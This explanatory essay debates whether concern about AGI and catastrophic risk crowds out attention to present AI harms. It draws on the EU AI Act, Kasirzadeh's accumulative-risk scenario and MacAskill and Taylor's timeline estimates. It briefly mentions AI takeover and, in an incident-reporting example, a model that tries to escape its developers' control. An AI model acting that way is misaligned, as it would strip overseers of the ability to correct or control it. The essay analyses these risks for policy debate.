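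One argument that long-run concerns crowd out present harms is that AGI is too vague to guide policy. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* describes AGI as a thought exercise that distracts researchers and policymakers from goals they could define and achieve sooner. The article cites a poll in which 77% of experts preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The poll is weak evidence of distraction, because people who fear AGI would probably give the same answer. This vagueness is a problem for a law that mentions AGI, but a law can instead apply to any model that passes a certain test or took a certain amount of computing power to train.

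The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gave an early reply to the complaint about money. It saw little trade-off in funding or talent, because people who care most about social justice tend to work on algorithmic bias, while people who care most about the distant future tend to work on superintelligence. If someone stopped funding superintelligence research, the money might go to asteroids or pandemics instead of bias. The institute also suggested that the media could give nearly all its airtime to current concerns. Some research addresses both current and long-run concerns, such as work on interpretability, which tries to explain why a model gives the answers it does.

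That reply works better for private donors than for governments. A donor who worries about extinction may have no interest in bias in hiring software, but a government pays for both kinds of work from the same taxes and may rely on the same few officials to understand both. To find out whether one displaces the other, researchers would need more than survey answers. They could pick regulators that started work on catastrophic risk on a known date and compare their later spending on bias and fraud with that of regulators that never started such work.

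Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fear of superintelligence has overshadowed another catastrophe. He retells an animated film in which a superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for Ohio and ends up ruling the country. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers take to be AI, could instead be the economic and political elite that AI will make powerful. In that case, people would still need to control AI's owners even if they solved the problem of controlling AI.

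Carvalho describes three ways this could go wrong. A few companies could absorb much of the world economy and then punish countries or rivals by cutting off their AI. Elites who no longer need workers or soldiers could dismantle public education and democracy. People who expect machines to outdo them could stop learning skills, which would make them still easier to replace. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thinks that in the worst case most people could live in misery or die.

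Carvalho's own scenario is speculative, so his complaint is that people have worried about the wrong speculation, not that speculation displaces present harms. Several long-horizon writers, including Kulveit and colleagues in their work on gradual disempowerment, worry about much the same danger. There is still a conflict over remedies. Carvalho wants strong competition policy to keep AI companies from becoming too powerful, but more rivals of equal strength might race one another harder and take less care.

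### Who gains from talk of AGI

The Nature editorial also claimed that doomsday talk helps technology companies, because governments that believe AI will be all-powerful will compete to have it first, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that if everyone believes the promise of imminent AGI, the industry's present course looks inevitable and opposing it looks futile. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, connects inflated promises of a transformed civilisation with unprecedented investment in a technology with no clear definition.

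*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and the resulting boom made people worry about extinction. Even if the worry did bring in money, that wouldn't show that the money kept people from dealing with present harms. Technology executives could cause distraction by opposing regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but recent corporate communications show that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. The paper also mentions agreements that suggest OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to use talk of extinction as a diversion.

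This is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the fear to avoid scrutiny, but a weaker one to the claim that they profit from it. A locksmith can profit from fear of burglary without having spread it, and the danger of burglary is still real. One can tell whether a company is using the fear by looking at the rules it supports. A company that calls for limits on some future superintelligence while opposing any duty on its present models gains a reputation for responsibility and gives up little. A company that delays its own training, as Anthropic says it has, does give something up. But even a costly rule can help a rich company if poorer rivals can't afford to comply.

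The editorial's point about competition between nations is also about catastrophe, since it warned that a race to build AI weapons is already increasing the risk of a disastrous war. Someone who accepts this has a reason to talk about AI's dangers more carefully, and perhaps to stop describing AI as a prize, but little reason to stop talking about disasters.

### What the two labels mix together

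Much of the dispute assumes that problems divide neatly into near-term and long-term ones. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, went further and named two camps of researchers, "presentists" and "futurists". Prunkl and Whittlestone sort the differences that "near-term" and "long-term" mix together into four kinds:

- **Capabilities:** whether the problem comes from existing AI or from much more advanced AI.
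- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or extend far into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate.
- **Extremity:** whether the harm could be very large.

Near-term and long-term concerns differ by degree along several dimensions. Sorting them into two groups hides combinations such as the long-run effects of present technology, which Prunkl and Whittlestone consider neglected. For example, AI systems that need a great deal of personal data may already be changing what people expect to keep private, and later generations may inherit those expectations.

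The European Union's AI Act, parts of which already apply in 2026, is a useful test of whether long-run concerns crowd out present harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the Act as an example of regulation that sorts AI by risk level. The Act bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Its rules for AI in hiring apply later.

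| | Social scoring | AI in hiring | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing | Existing | Existing, and stronger ones as they appear |
| Impacts | Immediate, but lasting if a regime relies on it | Immediate, but able to widen inequality for generations | Anything from a brief cyberattack to a permanent loss of control |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood | Fairly well understood | Partly documented, partly speculative |
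| Extremity | Serious, and severe under a dictatorship | Serious for many people, rarely fatal | Possibly catastrophic |

Some measures address both present harms and long-run risks. A duty to report incidents, for instance, would help regulators whether a model had leaked patients' records or tried to escape its developers' control.

The EU AI Act shows that legislators can take on catastrophic risk without dropping present harms. The first draft, in 2021, already covered hiring, and negotiators kept the original rules when they later added rules on general-purpose models. The duties on the most capable models did come into effect before the rules on hiring, which might suggest that catastrophic risk diverts lawmakers, but the bans on practices like social scoring came into effect earlier still. This is one law, and negotiators might have written better rules on hiring if they had had less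 to discuss.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, had already called the division a mistake. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and research because these could shape what comes later, and that people worried about the present can use the first group's work on forecasting and contingencies. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly suggest that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

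The two sides could also cooperate without settling their differences. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not why. One legislator might support independent safety tests because a model discriminates against patients, and another because a later model might help someone make a virus. The agreement becomes harder to maintain when there is money to test for only one of these risks.

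### When small harms add up

Kasirzadeh offers a stronger reason to connect present harms with long-run ones. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, which she calls decisive, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust their governments or one another, so nobody can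 organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Harms that look minor can be serious in combination. Suppose five safeguards, such as backup power, working banks and trusted officials, stand between a blackout and general collapse. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all five fail once in 100,000 blackouts. If AI raises each chance to 30%, all five fail about once in 410 blackouts, which is 243 times as often. Restoring one safeguard to its old reliability would cut the chance of collapse by two-thirds. These figures are invented, and in a real crisis the failures wouldn't be independent. People who can't get money out of a bank, for example, are less likely to trust officials, so the true danger could be higher.

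*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that existing AI could worsen other existential dangers without causing a catastrophe by itself. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy might keep growing while people lose control of it.

The last step in Kasirzadeh's argument, that the collapse would be existential, is the hardest to defend. Civilisations have collapsed before, and people elsewhere carried on or later rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Connection explains why a failure would spread, but not why nobody could recover from it. Economies recovered from Covid within a few years, partly because countries could send one another vaccines and supplies.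 To be existential, the scenario needs a reason why the survivors could never rebuild, such as an engineered disease or a regime that prevented them from trying.

Critics might also say that nobody could predict how so many disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it is realistic. She wants regulators to monitor for early signs that society is approaching a dangerous threshold, though she accepts that building a system to do this would be a lot of work. She also accepts that researchers should test the hypothesis with simulations, since the feedback loops could lead to either collapse or recovery depending on their strengths, which nobody has measured.

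She would treat superintelligence somewhat like nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and central control. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread between banks. A regulator that assessed each system separately could approve many of them and miss their combined effects.

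People who care about present harms may not want the case for addressing them to rest on preventing societal collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. Suppose a biased program unfairly denies loans to 10,000 people without making society any more fragile. The unfairness to them is a reason to fix the program, but a government that acted only to prevent collapse could ignore it.

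### How AGI forecasts move the boundary

If "near-term" means within a few years, the same problem can be long-term under one forecast and near-term under another. An AI takeover is a near-term concern for the half of Epoch AI's respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel in 2026 put AGI at 2050, when today's schoolchildren will be mid-career.

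The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, with AGI defined as AI that does better than highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who accepts 2050 as the median under that condition, but sees a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, should give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon provide the best argument for letting one concern crowd out the rest. If AI might take over next year, reforming hiring software can wait, and so can most slower work on AI safety. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, challenges part of this argument. MacAskill and Taylor separate how likely each timeline is from how much good people could do if it were correct, which they call leverage. They compare worlds in which AI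 fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

An early date arguably has higher leverage because fewer people are preparing for it and a takeover would be more likely. A later date gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so they estimate the chances of meeting four further conditions for a near-best future. Each estimate assumes that AI doesn't take over and that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

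| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect and bargain successfully | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
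| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

The last row is the product of the four chances. The note gives 14% for Taylor's 2045 estimate, but her figures multiply to 16%, which slightly narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045.

Preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world on Taylor's figures, and about 1.5 times as much on MacAskill's. Suppose a funder could either prepare for 2027, reducing the risk of takeover by 1.4 percentage points if that date is right, or prepare for 2035, reducing it by one point if that date is right. If the dates are equally likely, preparing for 2027 is better on Taylor's figures and preparing for 2035 is better on MacAskill's. If 2035 is twice as likely, preparing for 2035 is better on both.

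MacAskill and Taylor warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The 2045 world scores badly largely because they expect China to have more influence by then, which they think would make extreme concentration of power more likely. A reader who thinks an American monopoly would be just as dangerous would get different results. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately may do the most good by preparing for short timelines, while funders should focus on dates nearer 2035. They suggest that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups or helping the public reason well, tentatively plan for 2045. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* similarly recommends that staff at leading AI companies concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

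The note compares kinds of long-run work but doesn't weigh them against helping people whom AI harms today. It does undermine the argument that, because AGI may come very soon, only emergency work matters. Helping the public reason well is also a goal of people worried about present-day disinformation.

An official who can't tell whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050 can favour measures that are useful either way. Backup systems for hospitals and power grids limit the damage from ordinary criminals now, and would help against more capable AI later. Other choices depend more on the date. A programme that introduces high-school students to AI safety will achieve little before 2028, and a plan that uses only today's safety techniques may be obsolete by 2050. A government that can afford only one of these has to estimate how likely each date is.
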